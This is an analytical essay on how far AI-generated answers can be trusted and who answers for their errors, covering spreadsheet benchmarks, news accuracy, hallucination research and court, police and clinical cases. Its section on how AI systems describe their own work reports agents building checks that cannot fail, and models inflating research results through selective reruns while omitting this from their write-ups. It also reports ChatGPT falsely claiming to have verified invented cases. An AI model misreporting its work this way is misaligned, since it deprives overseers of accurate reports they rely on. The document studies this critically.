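In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) argues that inventing new categories does little to help people decide what to believe and can exclude interesting cases. Freiman, for example, later defined "AI-testimony" as output that no human was directly involved in producing. Bell imagines a student who generates several essays with AI and hands one in. The professor realises that an AI system wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. The essay might not count as AI-testimony because the student chose it.

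Bell would instead treat the AI system as a human testifier for a particular question, without claiming that it is one. The approach borrows from Mary Hesse's work on analogies in science. The person and the system must share observable features that support the conclusion in the person's case, and there must be no known difference between them that would undermine the conclusion for the system.

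A layperson choosing between two human experts can look at their track records, their interests and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks the same approach works for choosing between two AI systems. Track records are probably still useful, provided nobody has changed the model since. Agreement between models is less useful than agreement between experts, because different models often make the same mistakes. Bell's conditions allow for this difference only once somebody knows about it, and researchers found it by testing models. Bell accepts that the comparison is a poor guide to questions about how a system works inside, such as what training it needs before its answers can justify belief.

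### Why a follow-up question is not cross-examination

Socrates complained that written words can't answer questions. A chatbot can answer them, but its answers may be worth little. Magnus recalls a 2023 case in which a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had supplied were real. ChatGPT said it had double-checked and that they were in legal databases. It couldn't consult those databases, and the cases did not exist. A judge fined two lawyers for citing them.

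A witness asked how she knows something can draw on her memory of the event, which may include details she left out of her earlier statement. A language model asked the same question produces its explanation the way it produced its first answer, by continuing the text so far, which now includes that answer. Unless it retrieves something new, it gets no new information about the event. Its explanation may sound reasonable but have little to do with what led to the answer. Some systems write out their reasoning before answering, which can help, but that text may omit something that affected the result.

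Witnesses can also be wrong about why they believe something. Monarch's finance director was certain nobody had lied at the Munich meeting, but questioning showed he was relying on how he thought he would have felt. Still, he had been in the room and faced penalties for lying in court. A chatbot faces no such penalties, and if a user starts a new conversation and gets a different answer, nobody has to explain the change.

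A follow-up question is more useful when it brings in outside evidence. A user can ask where a figure came from and open the source, or have the system redo a calculation in a spreadsheet. If the head teacher uploads the fair's workbook and asks whether the £431 for the cake stall includes the £25 of change, the system may find that the sheet has no column for change, and she will have to ask the volunteer what was in the tin.

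### Four sources compared

The best description of an AI answer depends on what people have done to support it. Suppose an accounts office tests a system on 500 of its own invoices and finds ten wrong totals, an error rate of about 2 percent. Staff can then treat the next total much like an instrument reading, as long as the model and the type of invoice stay the same. If an accountant checks a total and signs for it, it becomes her testimony. If an answer quotes a contract and links to it, the reader can rely on the contract. The last column of the table describes an ordinary chatbot answer without such support.

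| | Witness | Spreadsheet | Thermometer | AI answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it stay the same? | Often not, as memory and wording change | Yes, until someone edits it | Gives nearly the same reading at the same temperature | Saved text does, but asking again may bring a different answer |
| Can people question it? | Yes, including about how the witness knows | No, but they can inspect formulas and ask whoever made it | No, but they can test it against another | It replies, but without a memory of the event |
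| Is there an identifiable author? | Yes | Usually, if the file's history survives | No, only a manufacturer | No, only a developer, unless a person adopts the answer |
| Do people know its error rate for this use? | Rarely | Rarely, without testing that file | Usually, if someone has calibrated it | Rarely, even if the model has scores on general tests |
| Can people trace its basis? | Partly, by questioning | Formulas yes, typed figures only if their sources survive | Yes, through its mechanism and calibration | Only where it gives sources or working that they can check |

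## How accurate AI-generated content is

The error rate of AI systems depends on the task. Researchers have measured accuracy on several tasks in detail, including answering questions from an existing spreadsheet and building a new one, which both matter to any organisation with a source of truth.

### Answering questions from a spreadsheet

*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) tested whether AI agents can answer a professional's question about an unfamiliar file. The three researchers work for Surge AI, a company that ranks AI models. People in 13 fields, from construction to insurance, wrote 70 requests the way they would put them to a colleague, and each supplied a complete workbook or CSV file. The median file had about 3,600 filled cells, and the requests rarely said where to look. An agent had up to an hour with the file and tried each request five times. Another AI system graded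 the answers against about 11 criteria per request on average, and an attempt passed only if it met all the criteria for that request.

The best of the 20 model configurations, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3 percent of attempts, and the median configuration passed 19.3 percent. The requests are probably harder than ordinary office work because each author started from a task that AI models had already failed.

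Muse Spark 1.3, an AI model, was asked for a table of tenancies where a rent discount was ending or where there was still time to use a break (a right to end the lease early). Nine tenancies qualified. The model listed six, all correctly, but left out three that qualified only because the tenant could leave early. Those breaks were on a separate tab, and a filter hid one of them.

Anyone who checked the six tenancies line by line would have found nothing wrong. But a manager who relied on the table could have counted on rent from three tenants who were free to leave. People who inspect spreadsheets also struggle with omissions, which Panko thinks they almost never catch.

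In 24 of the 70 tasks, the agent had to work out which tab, series or record to rely on. A summary total might leave out a row, a tab's name might give the wrong year, or projections might sit next to confirmed figures. The people who use such a file every day know which tab is out of date and agree on a source of truth, but they rarely note this in the file.

In 14 tasks, the request contained a wrong figure or the file lacked the information to answer part of it, and a good answer had to point this out. For example, the head teacher might upload the school fair's workbook and ask who took the missing £250. In one task, the user asked for the codes that a clinical study used for arthritis and for being housebound. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave three of the eight housebound codes and did not mention that the study's baseline form had no field for arthritis.

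The same model also made two errors with a file that tracked product certifications. It recommended two products when only one was cleared, and it stated that the workbook did not identify who was handling a pending certification, although another tab did. A user can check a figure by looking at the cell it came from, but has to search the whole file to confirm that something is missing.

### Building a spreadsheet from scratch

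Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, had agents build complete financial workbooks. Their test, MBABench-2.0, has 101 tasks, the longest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The agent receives a file with instructions, assumptions and questions, builds a financial model, and uses it to answer the questions. To pass, it must get every answer right and break only a few of the more than a hundred good-practice rules that apply to each task, such as stating units and keeping typed numbers out of formulas.

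The best agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's Codex program, passed 16 percent of the tasks. Counting only numerical answers, the top agent got everything right in 59 percent of the tasks of medium difficulty or harder, and in 45 percent of the hardest ones. Poeltl and colleagues examined every workbook with a wrong answer and sorted them by the main cause of the error.

| Main cause of wrong answers | Share | Example |
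|---|---|---|
| Misreading the instructions | 44% | Paying a full month's salary twice a month |
| Poor professional judgement | 28% | Comparing a gross profit that includes other income with a budget figure that excludes it |
| Delivery or technical failure | 15% | Leaving every answer cell blank |
| Building the model incorrectly | 11% | Including 45 quarterly loan payments instead of 46 |
| No sense check | 2% | Letting the share of customers who use a product grow past 100% |

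For the 12 agents that ran on Claude or GPT models, misreading and poor judgement accounted for 85 percent of the failures. Stronger agents made far fewer mistakes in building or delivering a workbook, but they misread instructions and misjudged accounting practice about as often as weaker ones. Their formulas therefore tend to work but calculate the wrong thing, which is hard to see from the result.

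One task required a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days, a valuation, and answers to 130 questions. Seven agents misread one question in the same way and reported the balance of the shareholders' capital instead of the cash movement. Their workbooks therefore agreed on 933.6 million, when the correct answer was 26.4 million.

Only one agent, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork program, answered all 130 questions correctly, but it still failed the task. It had typed the dates and the ten-year period into the model, so a user who wanted a later start would have to edit the model by hand. The model also broke when key inputs changed substantially.

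### What a strict pass rate measures

One wrong answer out of 130 is enough to fail a workbook, so a pass rate of 16 percent does not mean that 84 percent of the figures were wrong. If each answer had an independent 99 percent chance of being right, all 130 would be right only 27 percent of the time (0.99^130). An agent with an independent 92 percent chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would meet all 11 about 40 percent of the time, close to the best score on GDP.xlsx. Real errors are not independent, so these calculations only illustrate how a fairly accurate agent can fail most of its tasks. Because a single error can fail a whole task, pass rates are not directly comparable with the few percent of cells that people get wrong.

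Partial scores can overstate accuracy. Poeltl and colleagues also gave each workbook a weighted score out of 100, and an agent that returned the file unchanged would generally score about 50. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90 at its highest reasoning setting, but no agent in the study passed more than 16 percent of the tasks.

How often single figures are wrong matters most to someone who needs one figure from a workbook, while the strict pass rate is more relevant to someone who has to sign off the whole workbook. Grading errors affect the pass rate, however. An AI system judged most of the MBABench criteria. When Poeltl and colleagues compared 1,152 of its verdicts with those of human experts, it agreed on 96.4 percent but missed 11 percent of the faults the experts found. They therefore describe the pass rates as upper limits.

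### How people do on similar work

Poeltl and colleagues chose not to test people on their tasks. They argue that a human pass rate would depend on the modellers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. That is true, but without such a figure readers can't tell how far 16 percent falls below the pass rate of a professional working alone.

Panko's profit-forecast experiment allows a rough comparison with people. Only 14 percent of the students who worked alone got the forecast entirely right. The top agents solve most of the easy tasks in MBABench, so they might well do better than the students on a forecast that small. But the students were not professionals, and an office would otherwise pay professionals to do the work.

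*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025) made a more direct comparison, using tasks from 44 occupations, including some spreadsheet tasks. Experienced professionals did each task, and other experts compared their work with a model's without knowing which was which. The experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 71 percent for its own GPT-5.2. These figures measure experts' preferences, though, and an expert may prefer a clear, well-formatted workbook without noticing a wrong formula in it.

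Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks from its staff's work and graded them by the standard it expects of people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports an average score of 65 percent for the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

### How fast scores are rising

Surge AI has continued to test new models on GDP.xlsx. On Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a page that ranks models on several tests, Gemini 4 Neon now leads with 43.1 percent. The table compares versions of the same model.

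| Model versions | Earlier score on GDP.xlsx | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 and 5.5 | 16.9% | 29.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | 23.1% | 32.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra and 6.2 Astra | 22.9% | 29.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and 6.2 Sol | 22.0% | 22.3% |
| Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 13.4% | 14.0% |

The test had only 70 requests, so a different selection could have moved any of these scores by several points, and the two smallest gains are weak evidence of improvement. The larger gains are more convincing because similar gains appear in other tests. On a set of long finance assignments, for example, Claude Fable rose from 18.3 percent in version 5 to 36.5 percent in version 5.1 and 43.7 percent in version 5.2. The 16 percent on MBABench may be out of date, since the study used Fable 5.1 and the first GPT-6 Astra.

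### Errors in answers about the news

Far more people ask chatbots about current events than about loan schedules. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a survey in which 10 percent of respondents used chatbots for news.

The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC organised one of the largest tests of AI assistants' answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31 percent, and 20 percent contained major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated information.

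So 45 percent is not the share of answers that were false, although news reports sometimes imply that it is. Gemini also raises the figure considerably. Radiodays Europe, a radio industry organisation, gives the rates as 76 percent for Gemini, 37 for Copilot, 36 for ChatGPT and 30 for Perplexity, so the average without Gemini is about 34 percent. The assistants refused fewer than 1 percent of the questions. In a May 2025 test by Radio France, one of them gave Francis as the Pope, although he had died the month before.

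The broadcasters have an interest in the subject, since they are campaigning to make AI companies accountable for the accuracy of the news their products give. The assistants tested also date from mid-2025, and the EBU reported that they had already improved somewhat since an earlier BBC test.

Tests from 2026 are more favourable, though they are smaller or cover narrower subjects. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers 22 of those questions, and Full Fact's staff marked the answers by hand. Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the main false claims about sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some presented old figures as current, and several gave a rule for one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. A few also answered the same question inconsistently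 over time.

Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. They wrote questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot's errors matter less if people would otherwise rely on search results that contain more errors.

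Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports that chatbots could get facts right but still subtly lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories by failing on context. Counting false statements would miss this kind of failure.

### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, attributes false statements to how developers train and score models. In the first round of training, a model learns to produce text like its training data. It can learn spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns. A little-known person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has seen too little about it can only produce a plausible date.

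Kalai and his colleagues proved a lower limit on such errors. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has completed only this first round of training should get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. The proof assumes that the model answers, so a model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know.

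Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess, as students do in exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers.

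OpenAI illustrated this with two of its 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions its staff chose for their difficulty.

| Result on SimpleQA | o4-mini | GPT-5 thinking mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Did not answer | 1% | 52% |

By the usual scoring, o4-mini is slightly better than the newer model, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer subtracted one point, o4-mini would score −51 out of 100 and the newer model −4.

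Kalai and his colleagues propose that tests state how confident a model should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs *t* / (1 − *t*) points. For a model with probability *p* of being right:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Answering earns more than zero points on average only when *p*, the model's probability of being right, is greater than the threshold *t*. At a threshold of 75 percent, a wrong answer loses three points, so a model that is 50 percent sure would lose one point on average by answering and scores better by admitting it doesn't know.

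Both spreadsheet tests mostly use the scoring that Kalai and his colleagues criticise. In MBABench, a blank answer and a wrong one both fail the workbook. In GDP.xlsx, an agent that admits it could not find a tenancy scores no higher than one that confidently leaves it out. The exceptions are tasks whose criteria require the agent to say that the file has no answer.

The explanation works best for facts that a model must recall from training. It doesn't explain the errors in the rent table, because the missing tenancies were in the file. A system with web access can also look up the Pope's name, but only if it searches and finds a current page. The low refusal rate in the broadcasters' study is what one would expect if developers had rewarded the models for guessing, but the study did not test the cause.

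### How accurately AI systems describe their own work

An agent that builds a spreadsheet often adds checks to show that the figures are right. In one MBABench workbook, GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years and then tested whether it lay between the lowest and highest of those years. An average always does, so the check could not fail. Several agents also built a summary cell that displayed "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. In a workbook by Grok 4.6, the summary formula counted only cells containing "FAIL", so it ignored any check that returned an error code. Poeltl and colleagues found such false reassurance in dozens of workbooks.

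Written reports can also mislead. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a method for training AI models. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's technique achieved 15 percent of the published method's improvement, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5's technique did not help at all.

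Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had rerun nearly identical experiments and benefited from lucky scores. If a useless method's score varies by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, which looks like progress. In the transcripts of their work, both models recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

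The write-ups also described the new methods in detail without explaining that the methods did little or borrowed from existing work. Like the rent table, the write-ups misled by what they left out, though Owen and Bye do not call them directly untrue. Owen and Bye could not tell how much of this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, and a single research task can't show how often AI reports are misleading.

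GPT-6 Astra, released later, was probably trained on the paper, and it scored highest by partly rebuilding the published method, SDPO. Its report did not credit SDPO or any other earlier work as the basis for its method. The researchers could tell that the method came from SDPO partly because the record of its work showed that the model had searched the code for "SDPO".

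## Who answers for an error in testimony, a spreadsheet or AI-written text

The AI models that played down their reruns in Epoch AI's test faced no consequences for it. An employee who filed a similar write-up under her own name might have to explain it to her manager, correct it and accept a worse performance review.

Accountability for a statement has four parts: an identifiable author, someone who can explain the claim, a way to correct it, and consequences for getting it wrong. A statement can have some of these without the others. At the school fair, the volunteer is the author of the £431 figure listed for the cake stall. She could explain that she counted everything in the tin, and the head teacher could then subtract the £25 of change. The treasurer's report and the governors' minutes would also have to be corrected. The volunteer would be a little embarrassed, but the mistake has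 already done more harm to the parent, whom people suspect of losing £250.

### What an oath adds to a witness's word

A witness in court has all four parts, at least in principle. The court knows her name, lawyers can ask her to explain, she can correct her evidence while she is giving it, and in England perjury carries up to seven years in prison.

But a witness commits perjury only if she knows her statement is false or does not believe it is true. Honest mistakes carry no such penalty, and Popplewell thinks they account for most false evidence in commercial cases. English and American courts also generally don't let people sue a witness over her evidence, because they fear that witnesses would otherwise refuse to testify or would shade what they say. Jennifer Thompson sincerely misidentified Ronald Cotton, and he went to prison because of her mistake.

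Outside court, people rely on reputation instead of an oath. They soon stop asking a colleague who is often wrong about train times. This only works among people who expect to meet again, so a stranger who tells someone the wrong platform loses nothing.

### Who signs for a company's spreadsheet

A well-run company gives each important spreadsheet a named owner, has a second person sign it off, and lets auditors inspect it. If a spreadsheet's figures go into the published accounts of a US-listed company, the chief executive and the finance chief are ultimately responsible for them. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, both must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. They also take responsibility for the company's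 internal controls. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the act was wilful.

An identifiable author or a sign-off does not guarantee that someone will explain or catch an error. The Edinburgh ventilation spreadsheet had identifiable authors, but bidders could not ask the engineers what the low values meant. At the Hobart racecourse, the people who could have explained the wrong figures resigned without correcting them. A sign-off shows that a reviewer approved the file, but Panko's inspectors found only 60 percent of the errors even when they were looking for them.

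It is hardest to decide who should bear the consequences of a spreadsheet error, because the executives who certify the accounts are far removed from the work in the spreadsheet. Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Five of his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, but he said they had hidden it from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, later ordered him to pay shareholders about $2.9 billion. The act also covers only financial reporting, so it doesn't require executives to certify other spreadsheets, such as a ventilation schedule or a list of horses' starting positions.

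### Invented citations in court filings

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and an AI system can make up a decision that looks real. When a lawyer signs and files a document containing AI-written text, that text becomes the lawyer's own statement. In US federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the law and the facts.

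The errors in a brief by Stephen Aarons, a defence lawyer in Santa Fe, went beyond invented citations. He was appealing the murder conviction of Oscar Sandoval, who is serving a life sentence, and gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript of the trial, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, a Reuters story from September 2026, reports that the brief contained false testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons signed it without checking it against the record. New Mexico's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, held him in contempt and referred him for discipline. A public defender took over Sandoval's appeal, which was still pending when the story was published.

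The French researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public list of such cases and had identified 2,334 by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it leaves out every fake citation that no judge noticed. Many of the listed decisions ended in a warning. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American entries on 12 October.

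| American entries in Charlotin's database | Number |
|---|---|
| All entries | 1,492 |
| Involving people who represented themselves | 885 |
| Involving lawyers | 587 |
| Lawyers' cases with a professional sanction | 116 |
| Lawyers' cases with a payment of more than $1 | 158 |

The median payment was $3,000 and the largest about $110,000, though these figures mix fines with the other side's legal fees. At least 313 of the 587 lawyers' cases, more than half, had no recorded payment or professional sanction. Some entries may be incomplete, but the typical consequence for a lawyer seems to be mild.

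Charlotin counted 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and he credits most of the fall to better AI tools. Part of the fall may be due to a delay in finding decisions. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, but he had counted only 117 cases for the fourth quarter so far, so some of the added cases came from earlier quarters. He told Robert that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered. His count can't be turned into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI text.

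Courts hold the signer of a filing responsible even when someone else drafted it. In 2025 the lawyer Felipe Millan filed a brief that a contract lawyer had written, in support of a woman's petition for release from an immigration detention centre. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, reports that the judge recommending sanctions ordered Millan to pay $1,500, take a class and report himself to the disciplinary boards of two states. He also had to report the contract lawyer to the board of a third. The order in *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), from the US District Court for the District of New Mexico, shows that the court had asked Millan to explain why it should not dismiss the petition, so his client risked more than he did.

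Buying a specialised product does not shift the responsibility either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing should vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

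The opposing side often has to check a filing's citations. A federal judge in New York ended one case over a lawyer's false citations, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* adds that he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. People without lawyers are less able to check citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) notes that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often don't know that AI can make up cases. It also describes sanctions as "reactive and unevenly applied".

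A correction can leave the error in place. In a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted that he had used AI to revise a brief without verifying its citations, and he filed a new version. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the new version removed the quotation marks from the invented quotations but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. An Oregon court called a similar correction a coverup. Several courts have therefore started to reward candour. A federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 wrote that she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

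### Police reports that software drafts

Several companies sell software that turns the sound from an officer's body camera into a draft report. In Heber City, Utah, one draft described an officer turning into a frog, because the camera had picked up a Disney film on a television. SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026) calls this the safest kind of error, because nobody would approve the report. A draft in which a suspect reached "into" his waistband, when he had reached "toward" it, would be much more dangerous. A tired officer could easily miss the difference, which could justify a search or a shooting.

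A report can disclose the use of AI without letting the reader see what the AI wrote. In October 2026, an Arizona state trooper arrested Anthony Quidera on suspicion of drunk driving. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper's report ended with a note that a program called Truleo had helped generate it and that the content reflected the officer's own observations. Judge Daniel Fenzel said he could not tell whether AI had written the factual allegations, so he could not find probable cause. He released Quidera, though the case could continue.

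Under the department's policy, the trooper was the report's author and had to compare the draft with the camera footage, and a supervisor had to review the report. Nobody showed that the report contained an error, but the judge had no means of telling whether it was accurate. If it was accurate, the public bore the consequences of the judge's doubt, because a man who may have driven drunk at 100 miles an hour went free for the time being. If it was wrong, the harm fell on Quidera, whose arrest record was based on it. Grigg (2026), in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, reported in late November that county prosecutors had e-mailed police agencies about disclosing AI in their narratives.

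California's law gives a court more evidence to examine. Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* requires a police agency to have a policy that every report written with AI names the program and includes the statement "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that the facts are true. The text on CounselStack also requires the agency to keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with an audit trail of who used the program and which recordings it used. FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* defines a first draft as one produced solely by AI.

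A defence lawyer can use the first draft to see what the officer changed. If the draft has "toward" and the report has "into", the officer made the edit and can explain it. If both have "into", the match shows only that the officer kept the software's word choice. The recording is the independent source, so the requirement that the audit trail identify it may be the law's most useful. Under the same law, a draft is not an officer's statement, which limits how a lawyer can use it against the officer.

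The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill had raised the concern that officers who trust the software too much will review its drafts less critically, and a signature does not prevent that. In *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (ACLU, 2026) adds that companies that sell police both the writing software and other equipment have an interest in what reports reveal about that equipment. He describes an incentive and does not show that any company has acted on it. If one did, an officer signing the report would have trouble noticing what the software tended to leave out.

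### Clinical notes

Doctors increasingly use "AI scribes", programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor normally reviews and signs the note. In a 2025 study in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, Elham Asgari and colleagues, several of them from the British scribe company Tortus, had clinicians mark the errors in 450 AI-written notes. Of 12,999 sentences, 191 (1.5 percent) contained a hallucination. The clinicians rated 84 of those, nearly one for every five notes, as major, meaning they could affect diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The notes also left out 3.5 percent of what the transcripts contained.

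These were experimental notes from 18 versions of the software, some much worse than others, so a finished product should do better. The researchers reported that their best versions made fewer major errors than earlier studies had found in notes by human doctors. But a rate of 1.5 percent per sentence seems safer than it is, for the same reason that a low cell error rate does.

A doctor who signs a note soon after the consultation can check it against her own memory, whereas a lawyer has no such memory to check an unfamiliar citation against. Later readers of the doctor's note have only the note. In 2025 the magazine *Fortune* reported that a London patient had been invited to a diabetic eye screening despite not having diabetes. An AI summary in the patient's file contained a made-up diagnosis and a made-up hospital in "Health City". The surgery said that a member of staff had spotted the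 mistakes but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The patient bore the consequences, which were minor only because the letter offered a screening and not a drug.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia uses a computer system to apply penalties to jobseekers who don't meet the conditions for their benefits. In December 2024 the government hired the consultancy Deloitte to check whether the system followed the law and official policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the government published it.

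The academic Christopher Rudge then noticed that Deloitte's report cited works that did not exist, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025). In an e-mailed query later released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, a journalist listed two invented books attributed to a real law professor, an apparently invented article and a real article with the wrong title. The report also contained a made-up quotation from a court judgment, according to Paoli (2025).

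Deloitte explained the cause in a letter that the Department of Finance released. After the research was finished, staff used AI tools to put their list of sources and draft citations in the right style and to shorten a summary of a court case. These look like clerical jobs, and people may check clerical work less carefully than analysis. Deloitte said in the letter that staff had reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. Six weeks later, in a letter of apology, the chief executive of Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

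Deloitte signed the report and its own staff checked it, but an outsider who knew the subject found the errors. The individuals are harder to identify because the government blacked out the names of the partners who signed the letters about the corrections. The department had agreed to let Deloitte use AI to analyse computer code, but it complained that the firm had apologised for "poorly transcribed citations" without telling it that AI was the cause. The department demanded the final instalment back, and Deloitte repaid A$97,587.11, about 22 percent of the contract's original value.

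The correction was fuller than the one in Delaware. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report. The firm fixed the references and the court summary, added a description of the AI tools used on the code, and replaced the published version. Deloitte said none of the report's findings changed. That may be right, but a reader who doubts it has to go through the sources again, even though the government had paid Deloitte to do that work.

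### When the law makes a company pay for what its AI says

In each of these settings, a professional had adopted the AI text. When a chatbot answers the public directly, no professional adopts its answers, and companies have tried to argue that nobody is responsible for them.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. The correct rule, on another page of the website, was that passengers had to apply before travelling. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the website was more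 reliable than another. He won about C$650 plus interest and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, but it treats a chatbot's answer like any other statement on a company's website, which makes the company its author. Moffatt's case was also an easy one because he kept a screenshot, relied on the answer, and could prove how much money he lost.

Mark Walters, an American radio host, had none of these advantages when he sued OpenAI. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false answer that Walters was accused of embezzling money. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, soon realised that the story was untrue and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any harm. His case would have been much stronger if somebody had believed the answer and refused to hire him, so the ruling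 does not mean that a warning protects an AI company from every claim.

A German court was stricter a few months later. After the chatbot Grok posted on X that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money, the Hamburg regional court issued an interim order forbidding Grok's owner, xAI, to repeat the claim. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement because the company had published it on Grok's account. The post was public, whereas ChatGPT had given its answer to one journalist.

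The European Union's new Product Liability Directive holds companies liable for damage caused by defective products, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. A disclosure rule like this would have helped the sub-postmasters, whose main problem was getting Horizon's error logs.

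The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss, so Jake Moffatt could not have used it to recover his fare, and the Australian government could not have used it against Deloitte. The directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. If a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose and the user falls ill, the user's lawyers will argue that the software was defective, and the company's may argue that the complaint is about information. Courts will have to decide whether such an error counts as defective software or as information. The European Commission had proposed a companion law to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

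### The thermometer objection

Someone who just wants to know what is true may object that accountability is irrelevant. On this view, accountability establishes whom to blame after an error, while reliability makes an answer worth believing. A thermometer can't be held accountable, yet people rightly trust it more than a shop manager who swears that the freezer stayed cold. Perjury law did not make Jennifer Thompson's identification accurate. Charlotin's explanation for the fall in invented citations also fits the objection, because he mostly credits better tools rather than the sanctions.

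The objection is right about any source with a known and stable error rate. Once an accounts office has measured an AI system's error rate on the office's invoices, the staff learn little more about the next total by asking who would answer for a mistake. They might reasonably prefer the AI system's total to one from a clerk who has a lot to lose but makes twice as many errors.

But people rarely have a measured error rate for an AI answer. Nobody had measured how often Deloitte's tools invented a book while formatting footnotes, or how often ChatGPT invented a witness while summarising a trial. A reader who can't judge the output has to ask whether somebody checked it, and that depends partly on what the person who could check it stood to lose from an error.

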